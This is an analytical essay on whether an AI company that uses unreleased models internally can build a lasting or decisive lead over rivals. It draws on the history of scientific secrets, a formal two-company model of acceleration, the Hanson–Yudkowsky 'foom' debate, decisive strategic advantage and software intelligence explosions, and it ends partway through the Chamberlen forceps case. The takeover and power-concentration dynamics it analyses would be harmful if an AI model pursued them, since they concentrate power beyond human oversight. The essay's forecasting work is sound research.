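# Private use and publication: does an unreleased AI model break the historical pattern of short-lived private leads?

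## The argument, and why a theory usually pays only when it is published

A private lead is an advance that one person or organisation holds and that others do not yet know about or have. A scientist with a finished but unpublished theory has a private lead. So does a company with a finished artificial intelligence (AI) model on its own servers, provided nobody outside has anything as good. Many scientists have held such leads, including Charles Darwin and Carl Friedrich Gauss, and the leads often ended because another person or group independently reached the same result. Sociologists of science call this multiple discovery.

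Forecasters are interested in this record because it gives them a starting point for estimating how far one AI company could pull ahead before the others catch up, a question with no direct precedent. A common approach is to choose a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class, and count how often the outcome occurred. That frequency is the base rate. If private leads in science were mostly short and did little for their holders, a forecaster who puts AI companies in the same class will expect the same of them. They will also give low odds to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.

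An unpublished theory has no effect until somebody reads it, but a company can secretly use an unreleased model for any work it likes, which may include building the next model. This difference could make the forecast wrong.

### What a company holds when it holds a model

A current AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. The know-how for building it, usually called method secrets, is separate and includes the algorithms, data and training recipe. A company can lose one without the other. A thief who copies the weights gets a working model but learns only part of how to build a better one, while an engineer who moves to a rival takes the methods but not the weights.

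*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses the term AI "systems" to cover the weights and architecture as well as additions such as lookup databases and particular kinds of prompt, because these additions strongly influence what the model can do. An outsider with only the weights may therefore get less out of them than the owner does.

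Release means giving people outside the company access to a model, either as a product that runs on the company's computers or as weights to download. It requires less disclosure than scientific publication. In *Priority of discovery in the life sciences* (2016), the biologists Vale and Hyman list what a proper disclosure needs: all the data with an interpretation, methods detailed enough for others to repeat the work, a stable and widely recognised venue, and a date. A company can sell access to a model without supplying the data or the methods, so it can release the model and still hold a private lead in how to make one.

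Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not the company releases it. Stix and colleagues define it a little more strictly, as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Their definition covers only the period in which a private lead can exist, because once customers have the same model, the company's own use of it is no longer an advantage over them. They draw on the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by 96 experts, which distinguishes internal deployment from external deployment to the public or to private customers and adds that "very little is publicly known" about internal deployment.

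In 2025, Stix and colleagues predicted that the most advanced AI systems would exist first inside the companies that develop them. They also thought it likely that a growing number, especially the most capable, would be deployed only there, possibly for as long as they were in use. They acknowledged a significant gap in what outsiders knew about existing practice.

### The five steps

The case for treating a private AI lead as a break with the historical pattern runs as follows.

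1. A rival's independent discovery often ended the private leads of the past.
2. The holders of those leads gained little power from them in the meantime.
3. The owner of an AI model can use it without releasing it.
4. That use can speed up the making of the model's successor.
5. So past cases understate what a private lead in AI is worth.

Premises 1 and 2 describe the historical record, and a sceptic about runaway AI leads will usually accept both. The dispute is over what premises 3 and 4 add.

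Premise 1 rests on counts of multiple discovery and of how fast secrets spread. *Merton's sociology of science* (2009) reproduces a passage in which Robert Merton, the American sociologist who did most to establish the subject, wrote of "thousands of instances" of multiple discovery. He thought discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are looking at the problem. That mechanism does not depend on what the first discoverer does with the result. If it carries over to AI, rivals with similar knowledge, similar computers and the same aim will reach the same result whether or not the leader has been using its model in private. But any such count omits secrets that nobody rediscovered or revealed. Evidence on theft, copying and staff who change employer also belongs with premise 1, because independent rediscovery was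 only one way to lose a private lead.

Case histories could undermine premise 2. If some past holders gained a great deal by using a secret without publishing it, the historical pattern is less uniform than the argument implies, and the interesting question becomes what those holders had in common.

Premise 3 is hard to deny as it stands, since a company has to run a model for tests before releasing it. But the premise is only about what companies can do. Whether they will keep their best models back, and for how long, also depends on money and competition. The relevant evidence is interviews with people in the industry and the conduct of the companies.

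The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which concerns the acceleration factor, or how many times faster research progresses with a given AI tool than without it. A factor of 1.1 would barely change the historical pattern, while a factor of ten would change it substantially. The evidence comes from experiments in which people work with and without a better model, and from AI companies' measurements of their own research. Formal argument is needed to determine whether step 5 then follows, and in what sense of "worth".

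### Why an unpublished theory earns so little

There is a good explanation for premise 2 in the economics of science, and it also marks out where the premise stops being true.

Merton discussed this in a 1957 article on priority, the claim to have been first. Vale and Hyman retell his comparison of a discovery with personal property, which at first belongs only to the scientist. They write that exclusive ownership "is of little value" because it neither advances the scientist's reputation nor serves science as a whole. To get anything for the discovery, the scientist has to give it to everybody in exchange for acknowledgement. A patent holder, by contrast, claims ownership in order to exclude others or charge them. Merton's article describes priority disputes that involved Galileo, Newton, Hooke, Cavendish, Lavoisier, Watt and Faraday. It is easier to understand why such disputes were so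 heated if credit is most of what a discoverer can hope to receive.

A scientist who keeps a theory private also goes without what Vale and Hyman call validation, in which colleagues check the work, repeat it and build on it, sometimes over many years. A claim to priority becomes secure only through this process. Without it, the scientist may be wrong and have no quick way to find out. An AI company can check its model more easily, by setting it a thousand tasks and counting the successes, and the programs the model writes can work without outside review.

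The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David turned the sociology into an account of incentives. In *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (1985), they distinguished two communities by their goals. Scientists, in that role, aim to add to a stock of knowledge that anyone may use, while technologists seek rents, the extra income that comes from having something others lack. They gave a fuller treatment in *Toward a new economics of science* (1994).

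According to AcaWiki's summary, *Toward a new economics of science* starts from the premise that research is very costly for outsiders to monitor, comes in indivisible lumps with large fixed costs, and produces knowledge that the researcher can keep from the public. A patron who pays for effort therefore has trouble telling whether the researcher is working, and may never see the result. Reward by priority, which gives credit to the first to publish, addresses both problems because it rewards only a public result that others can inspect. Scientists usually draw a fixed salary as well, so those who lose the race still get paid.

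David later wrote in *From Keeping ‘Nature’s Secrets’ to the Institutionalization of ‘Open Science’* (2001) that openness is "incentive compatible" with a system that rewards accepted claims to priority with reputation. A scientist who cares only about personal standing therefore still has a reason to publish promptly. The community benefits because fewer groups duplicate each other's work and others can check and extend a finding quickly.

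The rule is less strict in practice than in theory. Vale and Hyman trace the strict version, in which the first to publish gets all the credit, to François Arago, a nineteenth-century secretary of the French Academy of Sciences. They object that several groups have often shared the credit for a discovery although their papers came out at different times. A scientist who held back a result and was beaten to publication could still get some credit, but only by publishing too.

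### When secrets did pay

So the low value of an unpublished theory is largely due to how societies reward scientists. Where people were rewarded differently, secrets could be valuable, and on David's account this was normal before the late sixteenth century. Those who knew of new trade routes kept them secret. Craftsmen guarded their recipes even where no guild required it. Alchemists kept working in secret into the eighteenth century, alongside the new institutions of open science. A merchant who knows a trade route profits on every voyage but profits less with each competitor who learns of it, and publishing the route would bring him nothing to make up for the loss.

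Open science developed alongside this older habit and never replaced it. David calls the two regimes the "Republic of Science" and the "Realm of Technology". He observes that university and corporate scientists use much the same methods of inquiry. The regimes differ in their rules about disclosure and in the source of the reward. Dasgupta and David (1994) conclude that the norms of open science serve the long-run growth of knowledge well but are entirely unsuited to drawing the largest commercial income from the knowledge a society already has. Firms that employ scientists have to deal with both sets of norms. In *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, Gans, Murray and Stern (2013) give a theoretical analysis of the resulting tension between employees who have a "taste for science" and employers whose competitive position can suffer from open disclosure.

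Unpaid or salaried theorists with unpublished results are a poor reference class for judging what an AI company gains from a secret, because the company sells things and its income depends on having what others lack. The same would be true of a paint company, so part of what looks peculiar to AI is an old difference between science and industry.

The strength of the argument depends on which historical cases a forecaster starts from. Premise 3 alone seriously weakens a forecast based on Darwin and Gauss, because it puts the AI company in a different class from them. The argument is weaker against a forecaster who starts from manufacturers and their trade secrets. That forecaster already knows that owners exploit secrets in private and that industrial rivals tend to catch up anyway, so only premise 4 will be new.

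### What outsiders can see

Commercial inventions differ in whether their owners can profit from them without revealing how they work. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg coined two terms for this in *What Does the Public Get?* (2004), an article on how far patent law should permit research on other people's inventions. A "self-disclosing" invention, such as a new kind of can opener, reveals how it works once it is sold, because any buyer can take it apart. A "non-self-disclosing" invention can earn money while its workings stay hidden. This difference affects how much an inventor gives up by taking a patent, which grants a temporary exclusive right in exchange for disclosing the invention. The can opener's maker gives up little, because the first sale would have disclosed the invention anyway. The owner of a non-self-disclosing invention could instead keep it secret and still profit from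 it.

An industrial process is the textbook example of an invention that a firm can use without revealing it. A firm with a better way of making a dye sells the dye and keeps the process inside the factory. Rivals can infer from the dye's quality and low price that a better process exists, which is useful to know, but they cannot work out the process by examining the dyed cloth.

A theorem is harder to place on this scale. A mathematician can use one for decades without anyone noticing, which puts it at the hidden end, but most theorems benefit their holder only when shared. There are exceptions. A result that can be used to break a cipher, or to price a security better than the market does, can benefit its holder while secret, which puts the holder in much the same position as the dye maker. Strandburg's distinction concerns what outsiders learn when the owner uses a thing. For private leads,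 it also matters how much the owner gains from use that outsiders do not see, and for a theorem that gain is usually close to zero.

How well hidden a model is depends on what its owner does with it. A company that lets people download the weights has given away the model, but not the full method for making it. A company that sells access over the internet keeps the weights but shows customers the outputs. Rivals can sign up as customers and train their own model on those outputs to give it some of the same abilities, which is called distillation. A company that uses the model only internally shows outsiders neither weights nor outputs, so they see at most what the model helped to make. Such a model is about as well hidden as the theorem and can be as useful as the dye process.

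An internal model may be better hidden than the dye process, because the dye maker has to sell dye, while the internal model's product can be another model that also stays inside the company.

The comparison with industry is also weaker here, because a process for making dye does not usually produce better processes for making dye. A model that helps with research is closer to a scientific instrument. Azoulay (2024), in teaching slides for the National Bureau of Economic Research, lists new tools and instrumentation among the things that pass between science and technology. Someone who secretly built the only good telescope in Europe could have made one discovery after another with it, but the telescope would not have ground the lens of the next one. An AI model might help build its successor. Stix and colleagues warn that this could lead to a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which a company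 automates the work of its own AI researchers and the companies furthest ahead are best able to get further ahead. This is plausible as an account of incentives, but the strength of the dynamic depends on the acceleration factor, which cannot be worked out from incentives alone.

### Lasting longer and being worth more

An unreleased model might stay secret for longer than past secrets did, and it might be worth more while it is secret. Either claim could be true without the other, but people who discuss unreleased models often treat them as one.

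The value of a private lead is roughly the holder's gain per month multiplied by the number of months before a rival catches up. A theory kept in a drawer gains its holder almost nothing each month, so even twenty years of secrecy add up to very little. A company that uses an unreleased model internally may gain a lot each month, so a lead of only three months can be valuable, even if secrecy has not improved. But a company could also guard a model perfectly for years and gain almost nothing, if the model doesn't help with anything the company does.

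Evidence that rivals always catch up within a year therefore rebuts only the claim about how long a private lead lasts, not the claim about how much it is worth. Likewise, evidence that a model doubles the speed of research doesn't show that the secret will last.

However, the two quantities affect each other. Under the priority rule, scientists get credit when they publish, so they have a motive to end their own leads. Private leads in science are therefore short partly for reasons unrelated to rivals. A holder who profits from private use lacks that motive and so might keep a lead for longer. But private use also increases the risk of leaks. One person can keep a theory secret by not talking about it, whereas a model is only useful to a company if many employees work with it, and each of them knows something about it. It is not obvious in general which effect is larger.

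Once research speeds up, the length of a lead needs two measures. The calendar lead is how long after the leader a rival reaches the same level. The capability gap is how far apart the two are at one moment, counted in months of progress at the old speed. The two measures are equal as long as everyone works at the old speed. Now suppose that a rival reaches every level exactly six months after the leader, and that each company works at twice the old speed once it has a certain model. The calendar lead stays at six months. But a company working at double speed covers twelve months of old-speed progress in six months, so the capability gap is twelve months once both have the model. A forecaster who correctly predicted the calendar lead from historical base rates, and used it as the capability gap, would underestimate the gap by half.

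## Formal argument: what private use does to the length and size of a lead

An example with two imaginary companies shows how private use affects the length and size of a lead. Let x be a company's research progress, measured in months of work at the original speed, so that each company at first gains one unit of x a month. When a company reaches level M, its AI model becomes good enough at research to double the speed of anyone who uses it. The leader reaches M when the rival is at M − 6, so the rival is then six months behind on both measures.

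If the leader keeps the model private, it gains two units a month while the rival still gains one. Six months later, the rival reaches M with its own model, and the leader is at M + 12. Both then gain two units a month, so the capability gap stays at 12 and the calendar lead stays at six months.

Now suppose the leader releases the model on the first day and the rival gets as much use out of it. Both companies double their speed, so the gap stays at 6 units. The rival now covers those 6 units in three months, so the calendar lead has halved. If the model leaks after three months instead, the leader is at M + 6 and the rival is at M − 3 when the rival speeds up. The gap is then 9 units, and the calendar lead is 4.5 months.

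| What happens to the model | Leader after six months | Rival after six months | Capability gap | Calendar lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays private | M + 12 | M | 12 | 6 months |
| Leaks after three months | M + 12 | M + 3 | 9 | 4.5 months |
| Goes on release at once | M + 12 | M + 6 | 6 | 3 months |

The leader gets equally far in every row because it can use its model whether or not anyone else can. Secrecy affects the lead only by keeping the rival slow. How much this matters depends on the acceleration factor, s. If the rival gets the model after t months (six at most), the gap becomes 6 + (s − 1)t, and the calendar lead is that gap divided by s. With a factor of 1.1, complete secrecy produces a gap of 6.6 and a calendar lead of six months, compared with 6 and about five and a half months under immediate release. With a factor of ten, complete secrecy produces a gap of 60 and a calendar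 lead of six months, compared with 6 and 18 days under immediate release.

In these cases a leak or a release gives the rival a research tool but not the leader's secret methods. A rival who also got the methods would jump to the leader's level, and the gap and the calendar lead would both fall to zero. The result also depends on whether customers get the same model as the leader's staff. If the version on sale raises the rival's speed to only 1.5, the rival reaches M after four months. At that point the gap is 8 and the calendar lead is four months.

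### Why the calendar lead stays the same

The doubling at M is only one possible pattern. Suppose more generally that each company's speed depends only on its own level x, and that the same rule f turns level into speed for both companies, so that dx/dt = f(x). The calendar lead is the time the rival needs to climb from its own level to the leader's, which is the sum of dx/f(x) over all the small steps in between. In a short time dt, the leader climbs f(x)dt, which adds dt to that sum, while the rival's own climb subtracts dt. These changes cancel for any f, so the calendar lead stays constant.

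The capability gap does change, because it equals the calendar lead multiplied by the leader's average speed over that time. Two trains that leave the same station an hour apart and run at the same speed on each stretch of track stay an hour apart, but the distance between them grows on fast stretches and shrinks on slow ones.

So a gap that has widened can close again without the rival doing anything clever. Suppose the model speeds up only the research between M and M + 12, after which the old speed returns. The leader gets through that stretch in six months, and the rival gets through it in the next six. The gap goes from 6 to 12 and back to 6. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a set of economic models of AI research, describes temporary "growth spurts" of this kind as likely, because AI will help with some parts of training more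 than with others. For example, if the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, nobody can more than double its efficiency.

Private use therefore widens the gap while research is fast and keeps the lead from shrinking as it would if the leader shared the tool, but it does not by itself lengthen the lead in time. A forecaster who expects a six-month lead because past leads lasted six months will be right about a secretive leader, at least in this simple case, but will overestimate the lead of a company that releases everything.

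A fixed delay matters more when research accelerates more steeply. A 2026 post, *Model access for third-parties*, discusses outside safety researchers who get models later than company staff do, but similar arithmetic applies to private use. It uses figures from the AI Futures model, which forecasts AI progress. On that forecast, the best internal model in June 2028 speeds up software research by a factor of 2.8, and one from three months earlier by roughly 2. In May 2029 the figures are 1,700 and 84. A three-month delay would therefore put outsiders behind insiders by a factor of about 1.4 at the earlier date and 20 at the later one. These numbers are speculative, and the post adds that they probably overstate the difference, since outsiders mostly work in fields where AI helps less than it does in software.

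### What would lengthen a lead

A leader's lead in time grows only if the leader works faster at a given level than the rival does on reaching it. More computing power could make the leader faster. Say its computers make it 25% faster at every level, so that after M it advances by 2.5 a month, while the rival will advance by 2. When the rival reaches M after six months, the leader is at M + 15, which the rival needs another seven and a half months to reach. By then the rival is more than nine months behind. The calendar lead grows by a quarter each time the rival reaches the leader's former position.

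The money for those computers comes from customers, not from private research. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better capabilities raise a firm's revenue, the revenue pays for chips and data, and these improve capabilities further. They regard this effect within single firms as "self-evidently already occurring". A company that withholds its best model gives up part of that revenue. In the two-company example, a leader who releases at once would have to work 50% faster than the rival from the first day to reach a gap of 12 after six months, the same gap secrecy would have given it without the extra revenue. Revenue is unlikely to buy that much speed so soon, but over several years a compounding advantage in computing power could be worth more than secrecy.

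Outside investment weakens this trade-off. Cunningham and colleagues note that it largely finances the spending of AI companies, so a company may be able to withhold a model and still buy chips. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* doubted that companies could keep their revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models. The reply was that existing models could keep spreading to new customers for a while, and that private demonstrations might satisfy investors.

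Stix and colleagues claim that automated AI research creates a "winner takes all" dynamic, but in the example the leading company's lead grows only in level, not in time. They cite the International AI Safety Report, whose reasoning is about economies of scale instead. The report estimates that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and a few cents per query to run, which lets the leading company serve a large market cheaply and leaves the runner-up at a disadvantage. A company gets this advantage only by selling, so it benefits from selling its model as widely as possible, whereas to gain from automated research it benefits from keeping the model private. It could do both by selling last year's model and working with this year's.

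### What would shorten it

Copying is usually easier than inventing. A rival who knows that something works, and has some idea how, can skip the leader's dead ends. Suppose this makes the rival one and a half times as fast over ground the leader has already covered. It reaches M after four months, when the leader is at M + 8. From there it moves at 3 a month against the leader's 2 and draws level at the end of the first year. A fairly modest speedup from copying is therefore enough to eliminate a lead that private use had been widening. The size of the speedup depends on how much outsiders can find out, and they can learn less about an internal model than about a product.

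Progress that reaches everyone on the same date also shortens the calendar lead. Published research and faster chips speed up both companies, whatever level they are at. If shared progress makes both ten times as fast, the rival closes a gap of 6 units in 18 days instead of 180.

Diminishing returns shrink the capability gap but don't necessarily shorten the calendar lead. If each step is harder than the last, the leader slows down, but the rival meets the same difficulties six months later and stays six months behind. The calendar lead shortens only if the leader has to wait for something that reaches both companies at once. Suppose nobody can get past M + 12 until new hardware goes on sale at the end of month twelve. The leader reaches M + 12 in month six and waits, the rival reaches it in month twelve, and they start the next stretch together. An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues includes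 an extreme case of this sort, in which better algorithms improve capabilities only as far as the available training compute allows.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether gains leak

The example assumes that a company's speed depends only on its own level. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether an assumption like this could hold. Their posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden, localised jump in an AI's abilities. He explained in a summary, reproduced in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, that by "fast" he meant weeks or hours.

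Hanson began with an imaginary firm called UberTool. It owns tools that are useful for improving one another, keeps its main improvements to itself, and concentrates on making its own toolmakers more productive. It plans to stay closed until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. UberTool closely resembles a company that uses unreleased AI models to build better ones. Hanson asked what it would take to persuade an investor that UberTool's plan had even a tiny chance of success.

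Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. For years he led a skilled team that pursued this idea, and in 1968 they showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are seldom enough, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" that accumulate in a large community of builders and users. A team like Engelbart's can therefore lead for years while depending on others for most of what it needs.

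To put numbers on that objection, suppose that only a tenth of the leader's progress comes from its own work and the rest from ideas that also reach the rival. A model that makes the in-house work ten times as productive then raises the leader's overall speed from 1 to 1.9. After six months of private use, the gap is 11.4 months of progress at the original speed, compared with 60 if the leader did all the work itself. If half the progress is in-house, the overall speed is 5.5 and the gap is 33 months. So the speedup of the company's own staff determines the gap only if they do nearly all the work that matters.

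Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. Leads are larger when past wins help with the next one and when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller when firms need each other's inputs and when information leaks. He noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated all others, while farming and industry produced much less unequal results. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in farming and industry.

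Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought recursivity and the advantage from past wins explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Hanson answered that he was not sure he understood the term and did not see why AIs would have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

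In a technical report reprinted in the same volume, Yudkowsky considered why the country with the most knowledge doesn't pull further and further ahead of the runner-up, as it should if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. The obvious reason, he wrote, is that knowledge does not stay within a country's borders. He and Hanson largely agree on this point about the past, but they disagree about whether an AI project would leak knowledge as readily as a country does.

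Engelbart's case is weaker evidence than Hanson suggested. A mouse and a hypertext editor leave the research to people, so the acceleration factor was probably small even within the team, and the team's loss of funding doesn't show what it would have done with more. But the point about outside contributions also applies to AI companies, which buy their chips from others and read published research. It is strongest against the scenario in Hanson's later book *The Age of Em*, in which a single AI system and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale (passage reproduced in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). It is weaker against a company that already has a large share of the world's AI researchers and computers, because such a company needs much less from outside.

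### When a gap becomes decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a project's chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage depends on the speed of the take-off, the transition from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable. The first project will probably finish the transition before the second begins if it takes only days or weeks, but several projects are likely to go through it at the same time if it takes decades. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in a discussion of take-off speeds on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, similarly expect a slow take-off to leave several powers competing. A commercial developer would probably license copies of its system, and competitors would have time to bring their own systems up to the same level.

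In the two-company example, the rival is six months behind whatever the speed of the take-off, but a slow take-off makes those six months matter less. If domination required a lead worth ten years of progress at the old speed, a company six months ahead would need to have averaged 20 times the old speed over those months. At twice the old speed, its lead would be worth only one year. Licensing, by contrast, does shorten the calendar lead, because it moves the leader towards the released case.

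Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a single AI project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual take-off. He put the odds of this at 30% or more in a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. On several occasions in the past 300 years, he claimed, the strongest state could have beaten the entire world of 30 years earlier. New types of warship, for instance, repeatedly made all existing fleets obsolete. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough at the higher speeds.

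To show how a project could get so far ahead, he imagined several projects, each with its own private innovations plus all the public ones. The project with the most private innovations is always in front, and its margin grows, even though the rest of the world together innovates more. He thought leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much as research, since the people and institutions would be much the same as now. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb. He also pointed out that DeepMind, the London AI company that Google owns, had kept going without ever making a profit.

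The claim about size holds up, since six months at 60 times the old speed equals 30 years of progress at the old speed. But the margin is thinner than Kokotajlo suggested. In his scenario the leader's advantage shrinks to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the old speed, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, so only the upper part of his range, 60 times or more, reaches the 30 years he thought sufficient, unless progress had become even faster by then.

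The weak part of Kokotajlo's argument is its claim about how long the lead lasts. A growing stock of private innovations widens the capability gap, but Kokotajlo treated it as if it lengthened the lead in years. If most of the acceleration comes from public innovations, everyone speeds up together, and a lead worth one year at the old speed lasts about five weeks when progress is ten times as fast. He later recognised this mistake and gave up that version of the argument. For a lead to last long when progress is fast, the leader must produce a good part of that progress in-house, so the dispute returns to Hanson's question about outside contributions.

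Because x measures progress in AI research, even a very large gap in x may not give the leader more power. The leader holds each advantage for six months, and if using it means building factories or winning over governments, that work may go no faster than before. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which affect the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones do not. They also think there is a real danger that small differences in technical skill between companies could lead to large differences in power.

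### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

A single doubling of speed takes the gap from 6 to 12 and leaves it there. For the gap to keep growing, each improvement must lead to further improvements at a rising rate. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson argued that this could happen once AI fully automates AI research, even if the number of chips stays the same. Better software would do more research, which would improve the software again. Davidson and Houlden model such a process in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Its course depends on the initial speed-up, how much software improves with extra research effort, how much is lost when many workers run in parallel, and how far software is from its limits.

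Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, distinguish this software loop from two others, one through better chip designs and one through producing more chips. This matters for private leads because a company can run the software loop entirely on its own premises. A better chip design helps only after somebody has manufactured the chips, and the manufacturer may also sell them to the rival.

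Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI progress can keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as staff and computers. They multiply three quantities: how much research effort rises with AI capability, how much algorithms improve with research effort, and how much capability rises with better algorithms. Progress speeds up by itself if the product is greater than one, but if it is less than one, progress slows unless outside inputs keep growing.

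They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. On their estimates, algorithms improve about in proportion to research effort, and a 15% improvement in algorithms adds roughly one point to the index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive, because that is enough to produce the next point. They calculate an actual gain of about 9% per point from Anthropic staff reports, which they consider very likely too high. At that rate, one point leads to a bit more than half a point, which leads to about a third of a point, and the gains keep shrinking. They conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger.

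This conclusion could change with different inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of a tenfold yearly improvement. If that estimate were right and nothing else changed, the threshold would drop from 15% to about 7%, below the 9%. Other corrections go the opposite way. Companies have steeply increased the computing they devote to AI research assistants, so research effort may be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would mean that each unit of effort achieves less. Shortages of data or of computers for experiments could also weaken the loop as it speeds up.

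Outsiders also could not easily tell when a company crossed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a "reproduction number" for AI research, by analogy with epidemics, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When the number is above one, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. According to the paper, a company can cross this threshold before any acceleration is visible, and can also progress quickly without crossing it. Tracking how many months the rival is behind would not help, because the lag is the same on either side of the threshold as long as both companies follow the same path.

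## Case histories: secrets that were used without being published

Premise 2 of the argument, that people gained little power from their private leads, fits Darwin and Gauss well. Darwin set out his theory of natural selection in an 1844 essay that he left unpublished. In June 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a letter describing much the same theory, and within weeks Darwin's friends arranged a joint reading of both men's work. Gauss became convinced that geometry could do without Euclid's parallel postulate, but he told only a few correspondents, and Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai published the idea around 1830. Darwin's theory did guide his own research before it was published, including years of work on barnacles, but neither man gained money, office or power over rivals from his unpublished result.

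Other people used their secrets. Five cases, from Renaissance algebra to modern codebreaking, show what they could gain, but because the cases were selected as likely exceptions, they cannot show how often secrets benefited their holders. The cases also help to distinguish using a secret from compounding it. Using a secret means getting something out of it while others lack it. Compounding a secret means using it in a way that speeds up the holder's next discovery. A company that secretly trades shares on the advice of an unreleased model is using the model, and if it builds a better model with the old one's help, it is compounding.

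### The cubic equation

Around 1515 Scipione del Ferro, a professor at Bologna, found a formula for cubic equations of the type x³ + px = q, where p and q are positive. Luca Pacioli had declared such a solution impossible in an influential 1494 textbook. Del Ferro told almost nobody. Ekert (2008) explains in *Complex and Unpredictable Cardano* that university posts were few and depended on reputation, nobody had tenure, and a challenge to a public contest could come at any time. The loser of a contest put his career at risk, and according to *A Mathematical Duel in 16th Century Venice*, a book excerpt published by History News Network, the winner could gain prize money, paying pupils, a chair or a higher salary.

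A mathematician with a private formula could set problems that his opponent could not solve. In 1515, mathematicians were rewarded for winning contests rather than for publishing, so a private theorem could protect a professor's income, although the same kind of result earned Gauss nothing.

Ekert writes that nobody knows whether del Ferro ever used the formula in a contest. Before del Ferro died in 1526, he passed it to his son-in-law, Annibale della Nave, and to a student, Antonio Maria Fior. Fior wanted a teaching job in Venice, and in 1535 he challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, a better mathematician who already taught there. All thirty of Fior's problems needed del Ferro's formula. Tartaglia solved them in two hours, while Fior solved none of Tartaglia's. Tartaglia's main reward was fame across Italy. *Cardano v Tartaglia* (2013) reports that he declined the thirty banquets he had won.

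Tartaglia had found the formula himself just in time. Ekert dates this to the night before the contest, while Tartaglia's own account, translated in MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan*, puts it eight days before the two sets of sealed problems were due to be collected. Fior had let people know that he could solve cubic equations, and according to *Roots of polynomials of degrees 3 and 4* (2010), this boast prompted Tartaglia's search. Pacioli had called the problem impossible, so the news that somebody had solved it was useful to a rival even without the method. Fior had held the secret for about nine years, and he lost his advantage by trying to use it.

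Tartaglia then kept the formula to himself as well. In January 1539 Girolamo Cardano, a physician and mathematician in Milan, asked him for the rule, or at least the contest problems with their solutions. Tartaglia refused, because a single solved case would reveal the rule, "with which many other rules may perhaps be found". He gave Cardano the rule on 25 March, possibly in the hope that Cardano's connections would get him a job with the governor of Milan. Tartaglia claimed that Cardano had sworn an oath of secrecy. Cardano's assistant Lodovico Ferrari, who was present, swore that Cardano had taken no oath.

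Tartaglia was right about the other rules. Cardano and Ferrari extended the method to all thirteen types of cubic equation that mathematicians then distinguished. In 1541 Ferrari found a solution to fourth-degree equations. According to Quanta Magazine, he reduced them to cubics, which he could solve with the secret formula.

Of the five cases, this one comes closest to compounding, since one secret result became a step in the next. But the contests contributed little to this. Tartaglia held the formula for ten years before it appeared in print, but he didn't find the substitution that turns the harder cubics into ones he could already solve until he read it in Cardano's book. Cardano and Ferrari got further in about two years by studying the formula.

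Their success also made the secret harder to keep. Ferrari's result could not be explained without the cubic formula, as De Angelis points out, so Cardano could publish neither while he kept his word. In 1543 he and Ferrari went to Bologna, saw the formula in del Ferro's papers and decided that Cardano was free to publish. He published both results in his *Ars Magna* of 1545 and credited del Ferro, Tartaglia and Ferrari. Three years later, when the formula was no longer secret, Tartaglia met Ferrari in a public contest in Milan and left the city after the first day.

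### The Chamberlen forceps

The Chamberlens, a family of doctors in England, had forceps for difficult births. According to White's 1878 lecture *The Obstetrical Forceps*, the inventor used them secretly in the first half of the seventeenth century and claimed that deliveries with them were faster and safer than natural ones. Donaldson (1912), in *Some Observations on the Use of Obstetrical Forceps*, names the inventor as Peter Chamberlen and says that three or four generations used them before the secret came out. The family sold deliveries instead of the forceps, because any buyer could have had the forceps copied.

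Phillips writes in *Men-Midwives of the past* that Peter's descendant Hugh Chamberlen acquired a large practice and a great fortune. Phillips dates this to the years after Hugh translated a leading French midwifery textbook in 1672, so part of his success may have come from the book. An older Chamberlen was physician to three kings, according to his tombstone in Essex.

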